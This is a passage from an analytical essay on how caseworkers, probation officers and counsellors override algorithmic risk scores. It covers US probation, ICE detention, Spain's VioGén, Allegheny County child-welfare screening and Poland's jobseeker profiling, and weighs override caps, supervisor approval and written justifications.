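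*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) cites two suggestions from tool developers, one for a 10% cap on overrides and another for a cap of perhaps 2–3%. It adds that researchers have not yet determined an ideal rate. Minnesota's officials also seem to have had difficulty choosing a rate. One draft of the Minnesota Department of Corrections' *Statewide Risk and Needs Assessment Policy* called for agencies to review their use of overrides if it exceeded 20% of cases. Another draft, apparently a later one, lowered the threshold to 10%. Neither draft gives a reason for its threshold.

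An evidence-based cap would depend on how often the tool is wrong and how often officers can tell. Both vary between places and between groups of people, so a single percentage is unlikely to suit every office in a state. Minnesota's cap is at least advisory, since overrides above it still take effect and lead to an investigation. But a manager who wants to avoid an investigation may start to discourage overrides, including good ones, when the rate reaches 8% or 9%.

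*Practice Guide to Juvenile Detention Reform* (Steinhart, 2006) describes risk screening as a way to decide which arrested minors need secure confinement. Overrides can undo much of its effect. Voices for Children, an advocacy group, examined one screening tool between September 2013 and August 2014 and found that 578 of the 1,191 young people in detention, or 48% of those detained, had scores that called for release. Officers recorded the reason for about two thirds of the overrides as "other", most often because they feared that the child might run away. A list of reasons can't prevent many overrides if officers can record most of them as "other".

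When a mandatory rule settles a case, the Maryland Department of Juvenile Services asks staff to record on a form what they would have decided if they had been free to choose. This captures disagreement that an override log would miss. The department also warns staff on the form that the presence of a listed factor does not necessarily call for an override.

### What federal officers did with their discretion

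The 2016 federal study covers 58,524 first assessments made between August 2012 and December 2013. Across the system, officers overrode 9.4% of them, which is within the 10% limit for a different tool, the LS/CMI. About two thirds of the overrides were policy overrides, and most of those concerned sex offences. Officers made discretionary overrides in only 2.9% of all assessments, which is also within the stricter suggestion of 2–3%.

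Nearly all the overrides moved people to a higher risk level, and only about 2% moved them to a lower one. When officers overrode a low-risk score, they moved the person straight to the highest level half the time. Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten found that, over the next twelve months, the people moved up did not have more arrests than others with the same original level. They should have had more if the officers had spotted danger that the score missed.

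| Original level | Arrested within a year, no override | Arrested within a year, moved up to high |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | – |

The pattern for violent offences was much the same. It is unlikely that the officers were right about the risk and that closer supervision prevented the crimes. Low-risk people moved to the highest level did get about three times as many contacts as other low-risk people, but people who scored as high risk got a similar number, and 32% of them still had a new arrest. To explain the table, supervision would have had to cut arrests by 28 percentage points in the first row, 21 in the second and 11 in the third, and it would be a strange coincidence if those cuts brought each group down to the rate of people who received no extra attention. Supervision may have had a smaller effect,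 with officers picking people who were slightly riskier and supervision cancelling out the difference.

The mistakes also used up staff time. Officers moved 1,271 low-risk people with contact records to the highest level, and each received about two extra contacts a month. Officers could have used those roughly 2,500 monthly contacts for people with a much higher chance of arrest.

The few downward overrides look better. Officers moved 62 people from low/moderate to low, and 6.5% of them had a new arrest, compared with 10.9% of those who stayed at low/moderate. That 6.5% is only four people, however. In the 2020 study, which followed 259,571 people for two years, officers moved 175 people down to low, mostly from low/moderate. Of these, 9.7% had a new arrest, compared with 18.7% of people who scored low/moderate and had an override of any kind. Officers may therefore have known something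 useful when they moved people down.

### Why two signatures did not help

Supervisors approved every override in the table above. A second signature is a useful check when the second person has different information or incentives, but a probation supervisor usually has neither. She relies on the officer's account of the case, and she will share the blame if a person under low-level supervision commits a serious crime. She therefore has little reason to refuse a request for more supervision but a strong reason to hesitate over a request for less. As a result, requiring approval mainly makes downward overrides harder, even if the rule treats both directions alike. The override data can't confirm this, because they don't show which requests supervisors refused or which ones officers never made.

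In the 2016 study, officers' written justifications cited drug or alcohol problems in 35% of discretionary overrides, although the score already includes them. Others cited criminal history or employment, which the score also includes. Cohen and colleagues (2020) call this double-counting. Some officers gave workload reasons, such as electronic monitoring or collecting fines, which take up time but don't make a person more dangerous. A supervisor could have rejected such requests just by comparing the reason with the list of items on the form.

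Having to write a reason also deterred officers less than one might expect. In 45% of the discretionary overrides in the 2016 data, the officer had written out a reason that qualified for a policy override, such as a sex offence or a mental illness, when ticking a box would have been enough. Cohen and colleagues suspect that officers felt a tick-box took away their chance to explain their judgement. For these officers, writing a justification was hardly a burden, so the requirement could not filter out weak overrides.

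The 2020 study uses the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how much overrides damaged prediction. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives 0.5. Among people whose risk levels officers overrode, the AUC was 0.67 for the original levels and 0.56 for the new ones.

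The AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51 for sex offence overrides, because officers put 93% of these people in the top level and so stopped distinguishing between them. For discretionary overrides, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.63. A category-wide rule would have put most people at the same level whether or not anyone wrote a reason, so this difference may not show that having to write a justification improved officers' choices. Federal policy has since changed to require officers to wait for a thorough background investigation before they assign a level to someone with a sex offence conviction.

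Cohen and colleagues nevertheless do not recommend banning overrides. Officers who could not override might manipulate the scores or supervise the person more closely than the official level requires, and either would be harder to detect than an override.

### Ontario and Quebec

Canadian studies also found that overrides generally made prediction worse, though override rates differed widely. *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo, 2012) examined the LS/CMI in Ontario. According to the 2020 federal study's summary, staff overrode the risk level of 35.1% of 1,905 people with sex offence convictions and 15.1% of 24,245 others. Across both groups, they raised the level in 14.9% of cases and lowered it in 1.6%. The adjusted levels predicted every type of reoffending less well than the original ones. *An Examination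 of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) covered 40,539 people assessed with the Ontario version of the tool. Staff overrode the level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. Prediction generally got worse.

Other studies in the 2020 review make it doubtful that a stricter office in Ontario, where staff exceeded the manual's 10%, would have kept only the good overrides. Guay and Parent examined 3,646 people in Canada whose assessors overrode only 6.5% of cases, and prediction still got worse among those overridden. In Ohio's juvenile system, where the rate was 7%, McCafferty found a decline in prediction too small to be statistically significant. Guay and Parent's study also weakens the hopeful reading of the federal downward overrides, because 144 of its 237 overrides lowered the person's level.

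None of these comparisons tests a cap directly, because the places differ in many ways besides their override rates. But they show that an office can keep its override rate under 10% and still override the wrong cases. Reducing overrides helps because fewer people end up at the wrong level, but the overrides that remain aren't necessarily the best justified.

These studies also do not measure everything an override is for. MHS distinguishes predicting risk from managing it. An assessor may accept that a man is unlikely to reoffend and still want closer supervision because the offence would be terrible if it happened. When studies measure accuracy by the AUC for any new arrest, that override counts as a failure. The results for violent arrests reduce this concern in the federal data, but do not remove it for very rare crimes.

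### Immigration detention without a release recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment for more than a decade. Evans and Koulish were the first to obtain its algorithm and publish how it worked, in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). According to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*, an officer asks a newly detained person dozens of questions, which can take half an hour or more. The software then makes a recommendation, which the officer can accept or override.

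Until June 2017 the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy* describes how ICE removed the release option on 5 June, leaving only detention and referral. In Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*, an ICE spokesman confirmed the change and said the tool could still make recommendations about bond eligibility.

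ICE staff could still release people after the change, but doing so took more work and more nerve. Before, an officer could release a low-risk person by agreeing with the software. Afterwards, someone had to override a recommendation to detain or decide a referred case without a recommendation to point to. Albright found that judges in Kentucky were more lenient when a recommendation supported leniency, which suggests that this difference matters. Vice linked the change to a steep rise in the detention of people with little or no criminal history. But the Trump administration was also pressing for more detention at the time, so one can't attribute the whole rise to the software. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* describes blanket detention of low-risk immigrants in the New York City area, which suggests that officers there were following a policy of detaining people regardless of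 risk.

The change also makes the override rate harder to interpret. If an officer detains a low-risk person whom the old tool would have recommended for release, that used to count as an override, but under the new settings it can count as agreement. Overrides toward harsher decisions can therefore disappear from the records even though officers are making the same decisions.

The best recent figures on releases come from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who examined the fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in that period, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or 3.5%, according to the news site HSToday. Almost all of those released were rated a high flight risk, and 328 were rated a high danger to the public. The auditors sampled 266 of these releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190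 of them, or 71%. If the sample is representative, about 8,400 releases lacked sufficient justification.

A supervisor's involvement therefore did not ensure that anyone recorded an adequate reason. Without those reasons, nobody can check whether the releases were justified. In *ICE's Risk Classification Assessment Process Was Not Consistently Used*, the inspector general recommended a formal policy on documenting decisions, especially departures from the tool's recommendations. That recommendation is now closed. If ICE asks for fuller reasons mainly when staff depart from the tool, and the tool cannot recommend release, officers who want to release someone will have to do most of the extra writing.

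### Overrides in one direction in Spain

Spain's police use VioGén, a system that estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions, and the system assigns a risk level that guides her protection. At the lowest levels, police check on her discreetly from time to time. At the extreme level she gets 24-hour protection, according to a news report republished by Alliance for HOPE. Officers could raise the level by hand but not lower it.

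The rule makes sense because a level that is too low may lead to a woman's death, while one that is too high wastes police time. Yet officers seldom raised the level. A 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases, so they raised it in at most 5%, as AlgorithmWatch reports in *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Later accounts repeat the 95% figure, but it may not reflect current practice. It also includes any cases in which officers thought the level was too high but could not lower it.

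Spanish officers raised few risk levels, and lack of room to go higher can't explain why. Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit, reports that 45% of cases were rated "unappreciated", the lowest level. Federal probation officers, who could move people either way, raised the level in about 9% of cases. One possible reason for the difference is that a Spanish officer who moves a woman to the top level commits colleagues to guarding her around the clock. Another is that officers may be less exposed to blame if they leave the score alone. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid of Madrid as low risk in 2022 after her husband beat her, and the police accepted the result. One case can't show how often officers should have raised a score, but it does show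 that letting officers raise scores doesn't protect women if they never do so.

Catalonia's prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to help decide on parole and temporary release. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter risk factors, and the program rates their risk as low, medium or high. Staff can disagree with the rating, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that their own evaluations match it in the great majority of cases. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi* says that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default.

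A 2024 audit of RisCanvi suggests a way to check whether staff examine the cases. The firm Dribia analysed data from 2015 to 2020 and found no serious bias by age, gender or nationality, Euronews (2024) reports. But the tool failed to identify prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend, and it underestimated the risk that young people and women would harm themselves. If staff were really reviewing the results, they should have raised the assessed risk for these groups more often than for others. The Catalan Justice Department told Ara (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents*) that RisCanvi is right 75–80% of the time. If that means at least a fifth of its assessments are wrong, staff who nearly always agree must be accepting many errors, though they may be unable to tell which.

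Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop RisCanvi, told Euronews that those in charge can change its points system so that more or fewer prisoners go free. Such a change, like ICE's in 2017, can alter thousands of recommendations at once without anyone recording an override.

### What a cap does to good and bad overrides

In the first section's model, the caseworker wanted to override 35 of her 100 cases when there was no friction, but she was very sure of only five. Suppose the office allows only 10 overrides and removes all other friction. The table shows the net value of her overrides, in the same points as before, if she is accurate and if she is overconfident.

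| Reviewer | No cap | Cap of 10, strongest cases first | Cap of 10, in order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +120 | +60 | +34 |
| Overconfident | −20 | +20 | −6 |

In the middle column, the reviewer saves her overrides for the cases she is surest about. The cap then makes the overconfident reviewer's overrides useful instead of harmful, but the accurate reviewer's lose half their value. In practice, cases arrive one at a time, and in March she doesn't know what will come in November. If she uses the allowance as cases arrive, the accurate reviewer's overrides lose nearly three quarters of their value, and the overconfident reviewer's still do slight harm. A person with a strong case may get no override because earlier cases used up the allowance. Near the end of the year, a reviewer with overrides left may use them on weak cases, since she has no reason to hold back.

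Overrides based on category rules also count toward the cap. In the federal data, these policy overrides were applied in 6.5% of assessments. A strict 10% cap would have left officers only 3.5% of assessments to override based on what they noticed about individuals.

Frankel (2021), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies a more refined limit. A firm hires using a test score and a manager's impression from the interview, but it can see only the score. The manager knows something useful but is also biased. Frankel models the firm's contract with her as a restriction on the share of applicants she may accept at each test score, and works out the best restriction both when the firm knows how informed and biased she is and when it is unsure. In some cases, the firm can achieve this with a simple rule that lets the manager accept anyone she likes, as long as the average test score of those she accepts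 is high enough.

Applied to probation, such a rule would count large exceptions more heavily than small ones. Suppose an office has 20 places in intensive supervision and requires an average risk score of at least 12, or 240 points in total. The officer gives 15 places to people with 13 points each, for a total of 195, so the other five people must have at least 45 points between them. She can choose five people with 9 points each, or one person with 5 points and four with 10. An ordinary cap would count five overrides either way. The average rule lets her choose the person with 5 points if she feels strongly about him, but she must then choose people with higher scores for the other places.

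The office would still have to set the required average, and to do that it needs to know roughly how useful its officers' impressions are. It would also have to monitor the scores, because the rule would reward officers for adjusting the inputs. Each point an officer adds to one person's score lets her choose someone else with a lower score.

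## Supervisor approval in child-abuse hotline screening in Allegheny County

Federal probation supervisors approved overrides that made risk levels less accurate, and the records didn't show which requests they had refused. The child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows more clearly how approval works. Staff there decide more than 80 times a day whether to investigate a family, and only a supervisor can dismiss calls that the county's software rates as highest risk. For more than a year, a fault in the software gave some calls the wrong score, so researchers could check whether staff noticed.

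### From a phone call to a default investigation

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation when someone reports bodily injury or sexual abuse. For most other calls, such as those about neglect, the county can choose to investigate ("screen in") or dismiss ("screen out"). The caseworker who takes such a call looks up the family in county records, assesses the danger to the child and recommends what to do. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of facts from those records to calculate a score from 1 to 20. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*). If the supervisor chooses to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score.

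The first version of the tool, which the county introduced in August 2016, contained two models. One estimated the chance that the county would place the child outside the home within two years of an investigation. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county dismissed the call. Staff saw the highest score from either model for any child in the family. The default depended only on the placement model, and the tool flagged a call as a "mandatory screen-in" if any child had a placement score of 18 or more. A call could therefore show a score of 20 because another report was likely, but not be flagged.

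Despite the name, a supervisor could dismiss a flagged call if she documented and reviewed her reasons. The rule combined a default, supervisor approval and a justification requirement. It made only dismissing a flagged call harder, because staff could investigate a low-scoring call without special permission.

How much the approval requirement hindered overrides depends on who was deciding before. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the caseworker as the decision-maker, who needed a supervisor only to dismiss a flagged call. Cheng and colleagues, who watched staff at work in 2021, report that a supervisor decided every call where the county had a choice. If that was also true in the early years, the supervisor only had to reject a default and record why, which is less of an obstacle than having to get a second person's approval.

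The second version of the tool, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) dates to December 2018, added a default to dismissal for calls with low scores. By April 2024, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the software defaulted to investigation when the score was 18–20 and the household included a child under 16. It defaulted to dismissal when the score was 1–12 and every child was at least 7. Other calls had no default. When either default applies, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" or "low-risk protocol" instead of the score, so they can't tell a borderline 12 from a 1. Supervisors can override either default, and the county says they do so regularly, but it gives no current rate.

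### How often supervisors dismissed flagged calls

Override rates for the first version of the tool vary by source. The county's 2024 paper cites an early study by Chouldechova and colleagues in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an agreement rate of 61%, which implies that staff overrode 39%.

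| Source | Period | What the rate counts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | August 2016 – December 2017 | Calls that displayed the flag | 34% |
| Allegheny County Department of Human Services | December 2016 – November 2018 | Calls marked for automatic investigation | 39% |
| Cheng and colleagues | August 2016 – May 2018 | Children whose corrected score called for a flag | 21% |

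The last figure is probably too low. Cheng and colleagues first worked from data that the county later told them not to use. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis on the county's preferred data and reports that the overall share of children investigated fell by about 10 percentage points after the tool's introduction. Cheng and colleagues' 21% also includes children whose calls should have displayed a flag but did not because of the software fault.

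Even the 21% figure shows that staff didn't treat the flag as an order. It is harder to tell whether they dismissed the right calls, because those calls didn't lead to a visit, so there is no investigator's finding to compare with the decision.

### The faulty scores

The fault was in the database queries that supplied the tool with facts about each family. Some queries wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long record could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later obtained scores recalculated from the correct data and compared them with the scores that staff had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls between August 2016 and December 2017.

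Among calls with displayed scores of 11–15, staff referred for investigation almost 60% of those whose displayed score was too low, but around 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, calls with the same displayed score would have had the same chance of investigation, whatever their correct scores. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families in the first group for services, compared with 15% in the second. Since investigators never saw the score, this is good evidence that the staff had recognised real problems.

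The pattern also held for the most serious calls, those with a correct placement score of 18 or more. Staff investigated them at roughly the same rate even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a weaker pattern for scores that were too high, which are the ones that matter for the approval rule because staff needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag. Staff declined to investigate 43% of the calls flagged by mistake, compared with 34% of all flagged calls. Overrides were therefore more common where the recommendation was wrong, as they should be if staff are examining the cases.

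### Forty-one wrong flags

The 9-point gap could easily be due to chance because it is based on very few calls. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalyzed the data with stricter statistical controls in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and counted only 41 calls with a mistaken flag. With a sample of that size, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points.

Fogliato and colleagues also tested whether a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely than no flag. They compared wrongly flagged and unflagged calls with similar correct scores, taking into account the allegations, the month and the caseworker. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged calls, and the families investigated after those calls were less likely to need services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard of statistical significance, but together they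 suggest that the flag led to some needless investigations.

This is consistent with the earlier finding. Staff may have been more sceptical of wrong flags than of right ones but still investigated some families they would have left alone without a flag. In that case, the rule would have prevented some good overrides without making staff accept flags automatically.

The fault removed far more flags than it added. According to the reanalysis, 1,958 (69%) of the 2,849 calls that should have displayed a flag did not. These calls seem to provide the missing comparison group, since they were serious enough for the approval rule but the fault kept it from applying. Staff investigated them at about the same rate as the calls that did display a flag, which might suggest that the rule made no difference.

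But the fault did not affect calls at random. Most of the calls that lost a flag also showed a score that was too low, and such calls led to services unusually often, so they were probably more dangerous than their correct scores indicated. If staff investigated these riskier calls only as often as the others, the missing flag may have lowered the investigation rate. The regression slightly supports this. After adjustment, a missing flag was associated with about 20% lower odds of an investigation, which would reduce a rate of 77% to about 73%. The lower displayed score may explain part of that difference.

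Comparing calls before and after August 2016 does little to isolate the effect of supervisor approval either, because the score, the default and the approval rule were all introduced together. Investigations rose from 65% to 77% among calls whose correct placement score reached the threshold and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest, so staff clearly changed which families they investigated. The obvious way to separate the three effects would be to compare cases just above and below a cut-off, as Albright did in Kentucky. Fogliato and colleagues considered this but decided against it because the tool's inputs change in steps, so calls on either side of a threshold may differ in important ways.

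The Allegheny evidence still shows that approval rules don't always produce rubber-stamping. Staff working under such a rule overrode a large share of the default investigations, and they used information beyond the score. But no group of staff saw the same scores and defaults without needing approval, so we can't tell how many more flagged calls they would have dismissed without the rule, or how well they would have chosen them. The strongest evidence of careful review also comes from scores that were too low, which staff corrected by opening an investigation, a step that required no special approval.

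In randomised trials outside Allegheny County, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, varied whether child-protection staff could see a score, and Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, varied whether supervisors in Northampton County could see one. Neither trial varied whether an override needed approval.

### How staff decide to disagree

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff could catch the errors. They could still open the original records, which showed the family history that the tool had counted as zero. Many had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records.

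The second advantage may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less-experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. As experienced staff leave, decisions may agree with the scores more often, even under the same approval rule. Newer staff may still be examining each case but have less reason to trust their own judgement over the score.

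Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. In one case, a judge had referred the family of a boy who was already in custody. The family had many earlier reports and had used public behavioural health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave a high score of 20, as the caseworker expected. The score did not account for where the boy was, but she wanted to dismiss the call because an investigation could do little for a child who was not at home. Another caseworker wanted to override a low-risk default because a mother was allegedly withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine, and someone had reported the same thing before.

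Nine of the thirteen thought the tool scored families with long records in public systems too high and families without them too low. A family that pays for a private therapist, for example, has fewer public records than one that uses a public clinic. They also complained that the score ignored the current allegation.

Asking for approval also seems to have been fairly easy. Staff sat close together in one room, and caseworkers walked over to a supervisor's desk to discuss a doubtful call. Supervisors questioned caseworkers about gaps in their reports, sometimes sent someone out to gather more facts, and consulted each other when they were unsure. A supervisor this involved in a case can add information, unlike the probation supervisor who relies on the officer's account. Caseworkers also assessed the family before running the tool, so the supervisor could compare their assessment with the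 score.

The county's 2024 paper describes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues in which some screeners reported feeling pressure to follow the tool or reluctance to do the extra work that disagreeing required. Some also reran the tool with slightly different data to learn how it calculated scores. They did this out of curiosity, because nobody had explained the tool well to them, but screeners could use the same method to change a score by adjusting the inputs.

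### Overrides and the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. On the county's preferred data, this policy would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. They narrowed the gap by disagreeing with the policy in both directions. In the original data, they dismissed a larger share of Black than white children whom the policy would have investigated, and investigated a larger share of white than Black children whom it would have dismissed.

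Some of that difference arises because the hypothetical policy would have led to investigations of many more children overall. Fogliato and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the number of investigations constant. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of 66% of calls involving Black children and 51% of other calls, while staff investigated 62% and 53%. The gap was still substantially larger for the tool (15 points) than for staff (9 points).

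Most staff said they did not decide by race, though five caseworkers said they considered it to correct for bias in who gets reported. Staff scepticism about long public records would also narrow the racial gap, even if staff did not intend it to, because Black families in the county have more such records on average. But the overrides did not clearly make decisions more accurate. The tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it in the first analysis, and 2 points less accurate with the new data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not settle the question with the data.

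These racial figures are also weak evidence about supervisor approval. The hypothetical policy starts at a score of 15, while the flag required a placement score of 18, so many of the overrides that narrowed the gap were in cases where no default applied.

### Free disagreement in Douglas County

Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, faced almost no obstacles to overriding a similar tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings held soon after the tool was introduced, covering 207 reports of possible maltreatment. Teams of caseworkers discussed each report for about twelve minutes on average and decided whether to investigate. The county randomly assigned some teams to see a score from 1 to 20, but only after they had reached an initial view. These teams were supposed to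 consider the score, but no score required them to do anything, and the paper describes no requirement to get special approval or give a written reason for disagreeing.

The teams paid most attention to very high and very low scores. They found middle scores useless, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the percentage of children with each score who later entered out-of-home care, which could have made a 12 more meaningful, but the teams never discussed those percentages.

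Teams never questioned a score that supported their decision. When a score did not, they usually looked for a fault in the tool, such as too much weight on old reports or on a parent's drinking. Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did leave out the current allegation, but the scores that teams accepted had the same limitations. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, and only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to act on a new sexual abuse allegation that it would otherwise not have responded to because the child already had an open case.

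Allegheny has no comparison group, and Douglas County cannot serve as one because its tools, families and way of reaching decisions were different. Douglas County does show that making overrides easier does not guarantee an open-minded review. One team there dismissed a neglect report with a score of 19, and a caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished and had soap, "even if it's small pieces". The decision may have been right, but under Allegheny's rule a supervisor would have had to accept that argument and record the reasons.

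## Typed reasons and committee approval in Polish and Swedish job centres

In Poland's job centres, counsellors could override the software without anyone's approval, but they had to type a reason that the labour ministry could read. They changed fewer than one result in a hundred. In Sweden, some types of override required no reason or approval, some required a recorded reason, and others required a committee's consent. The effect of each requirement is easier to see in Sweden because the same staff worked under all of them.

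The software in both countries sorts unemployed people into groups that determine what help they can get. Mistakes are harder to see than in bail or child protection, because when a man misses out on a course that would have helped him, he stays unemployed for longer and nobody can trace the delay to the decision.

### What a Polish profile decided

Poland introduced its profiling system in May 2014. A counsellor interviewed each unemployed person and completed a 24-question electronic questionnaire. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software filled in eight of the answers, such as the person's age, education and time out of work, from existing records. The counsellor answered the other 16 questions by choosing from preset options. Each answer earned points, which the software combined into one score for "distance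 from the labour market" and another for "job readiness". It then assigned the person to one of three profiles.

Offices profiled 2,239,503 people between 27 May and the end of 2014, according to the labour ministry's monitoring report, *Sprawozdanie z monitoringu realizacji nowelizacji ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia* (Ministerstwo Pracy i Polityki Społecznej, 2015). The table shows how they were spread across the profiles and the maximum length of each group's action plan, taken from *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* (Flaszyńska, 2020).

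| Profile | "Employment potential" | Help the person could apply for | Longest plan | Share of people profiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Highest | A limited range, including start-up subsidies; Profile II services if the office saw a need | 180 days | 5.4% |
| II | Average | The widest range | 540 days | 70.8% |
| III | Lowest | No regular programmes; only optional or outsourced ones, where they existed | 720 days | 23.8% |

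Few offices ran the optional programmes, so most people in Profile III had no help available. Profile II did not guarantee help either, because offices were short of money and counsellors had to choose among eligible people.

The ministry kept the scoring secret until a court ordered its release in 2016. It had adjusted the points to divide people into groups of a planned size, not to predict who would find work. The tool therefore has no error rate to compare with the override rate, so nobody can say how often counsellors should have disagreed with it.

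Jobseekers were in a poor position to ask for an override. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire from them because it feared they would give false answers to get more help. They could not appeal against their profile. The 2014 regulation in Dziennik Ustaw, Poland's official journal, required the office to tell them what kinds of help they could receive. However, some of the jobseekers Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska interviewed did not know they had a profile.

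### An override rate of 0.58%

Counsellors could change the profile that the software had chosen, but the software logged the change and prompted them to type a justification. It also displayed a green warning that all such changes were registered. Counsellors who accepted the result did not have to explain anything, so overriding the software took more work than agreeing with it.

The usual figure for the override rate is 0.58%, the share of all profiling cases in which counsellors changed the profile. It comes from a 2015 ministry report that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. The ministry's monitoring report gives the number of people in each profile but not how many of them counsellors had moved. If the 0.58% applies to the same 2.2 million people, counsellors changed about 13,000 profiles. The rate may have been higher in other periods, but it stayed below 4%.

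Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it. Overall, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, or about one in 172. If those who had ever changed a profile handled as many cases as their colleagues, they changed about 1.2% of their own results.

### Why counsellors left profiles alone

Trust in the software does not seem to explain the low override rate. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, yet some of them must have accepted its results nearly every time.

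Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska identify the typed justification as one reason counsellors were reluctant to override. Writing it took time and could lead the ministry to check the decision. Counsellors had little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less.

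Typing alone probably doesn't explain an override rate as low as one in 172 cases. If a justification takes three minutes and a counsellor overrides one case in twenty, typing adds an average of nine seconds to each interview, an increase of about 3%. A counsellor who cared about the result could have found the time more often, even though three minutes may feel much longer when people are waiting outside.

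The risk of inspection may have been the greater deterrent. In the first section's model, blame that falls only on overrides that turn out badly should not stop a counsellor who is sure she is right. In Poland, however, the ministry could see every change. A counsellor might have to defend even a correct override, so the prospect of a check acted more like an equal deterrent to every override. The ministry did study the justifications. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) cites a ministry report on why counsellors changed profiles in 2014.

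The 2022 article, which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, attributes the low override rate partly to electronic surveillance, ambiguous policy, working conditions and the way local managers passed on the policy. The guidance could be unclear. Training materials told counsellors that they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers. This test is mainly about honesty, so it gives little help to a counsellor who believes the person but thinks the questionnaire has missed something important, such as homelessness or a criminal record. Neither was among the 22 preset answers about obstacles to finding work.

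Counsellors also had less to gain from an override because a better profile only let someone compete for scarce places. In the first section's model, correcting an error the counsellor was sure of was worth 10 points. If moving a person to Profile II gives him only a one-in-five chance of a place, the correction is worth 2 points on average. If the trouble of overriding counts for more than 2 points, the counsellor will leave the profile unchanged, even with no doubt that it is wrong.

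In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues that research on oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected the conditions in which they work. She sorts those conditions into four types, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence supports the argument that these conditions matter, but it can't show how many overrides each one prevented. Every office got the same software and the same justification requirement, so there is no comparison group of counsellors who could override without typing a reason.

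### Adjusting the answers instead

Counsellors could also influence the profile in a way that required no justification. They chose the answers to two thirds of the questions, often fitting a complicated reply to a list of options that the jobseeker could not see. One question was what the jobseeker was ready to do to improve his chances of work. If he said he would commute for three hours a day, but only for good pay, the counsellor had to decide whether to tick the box for long commutes.

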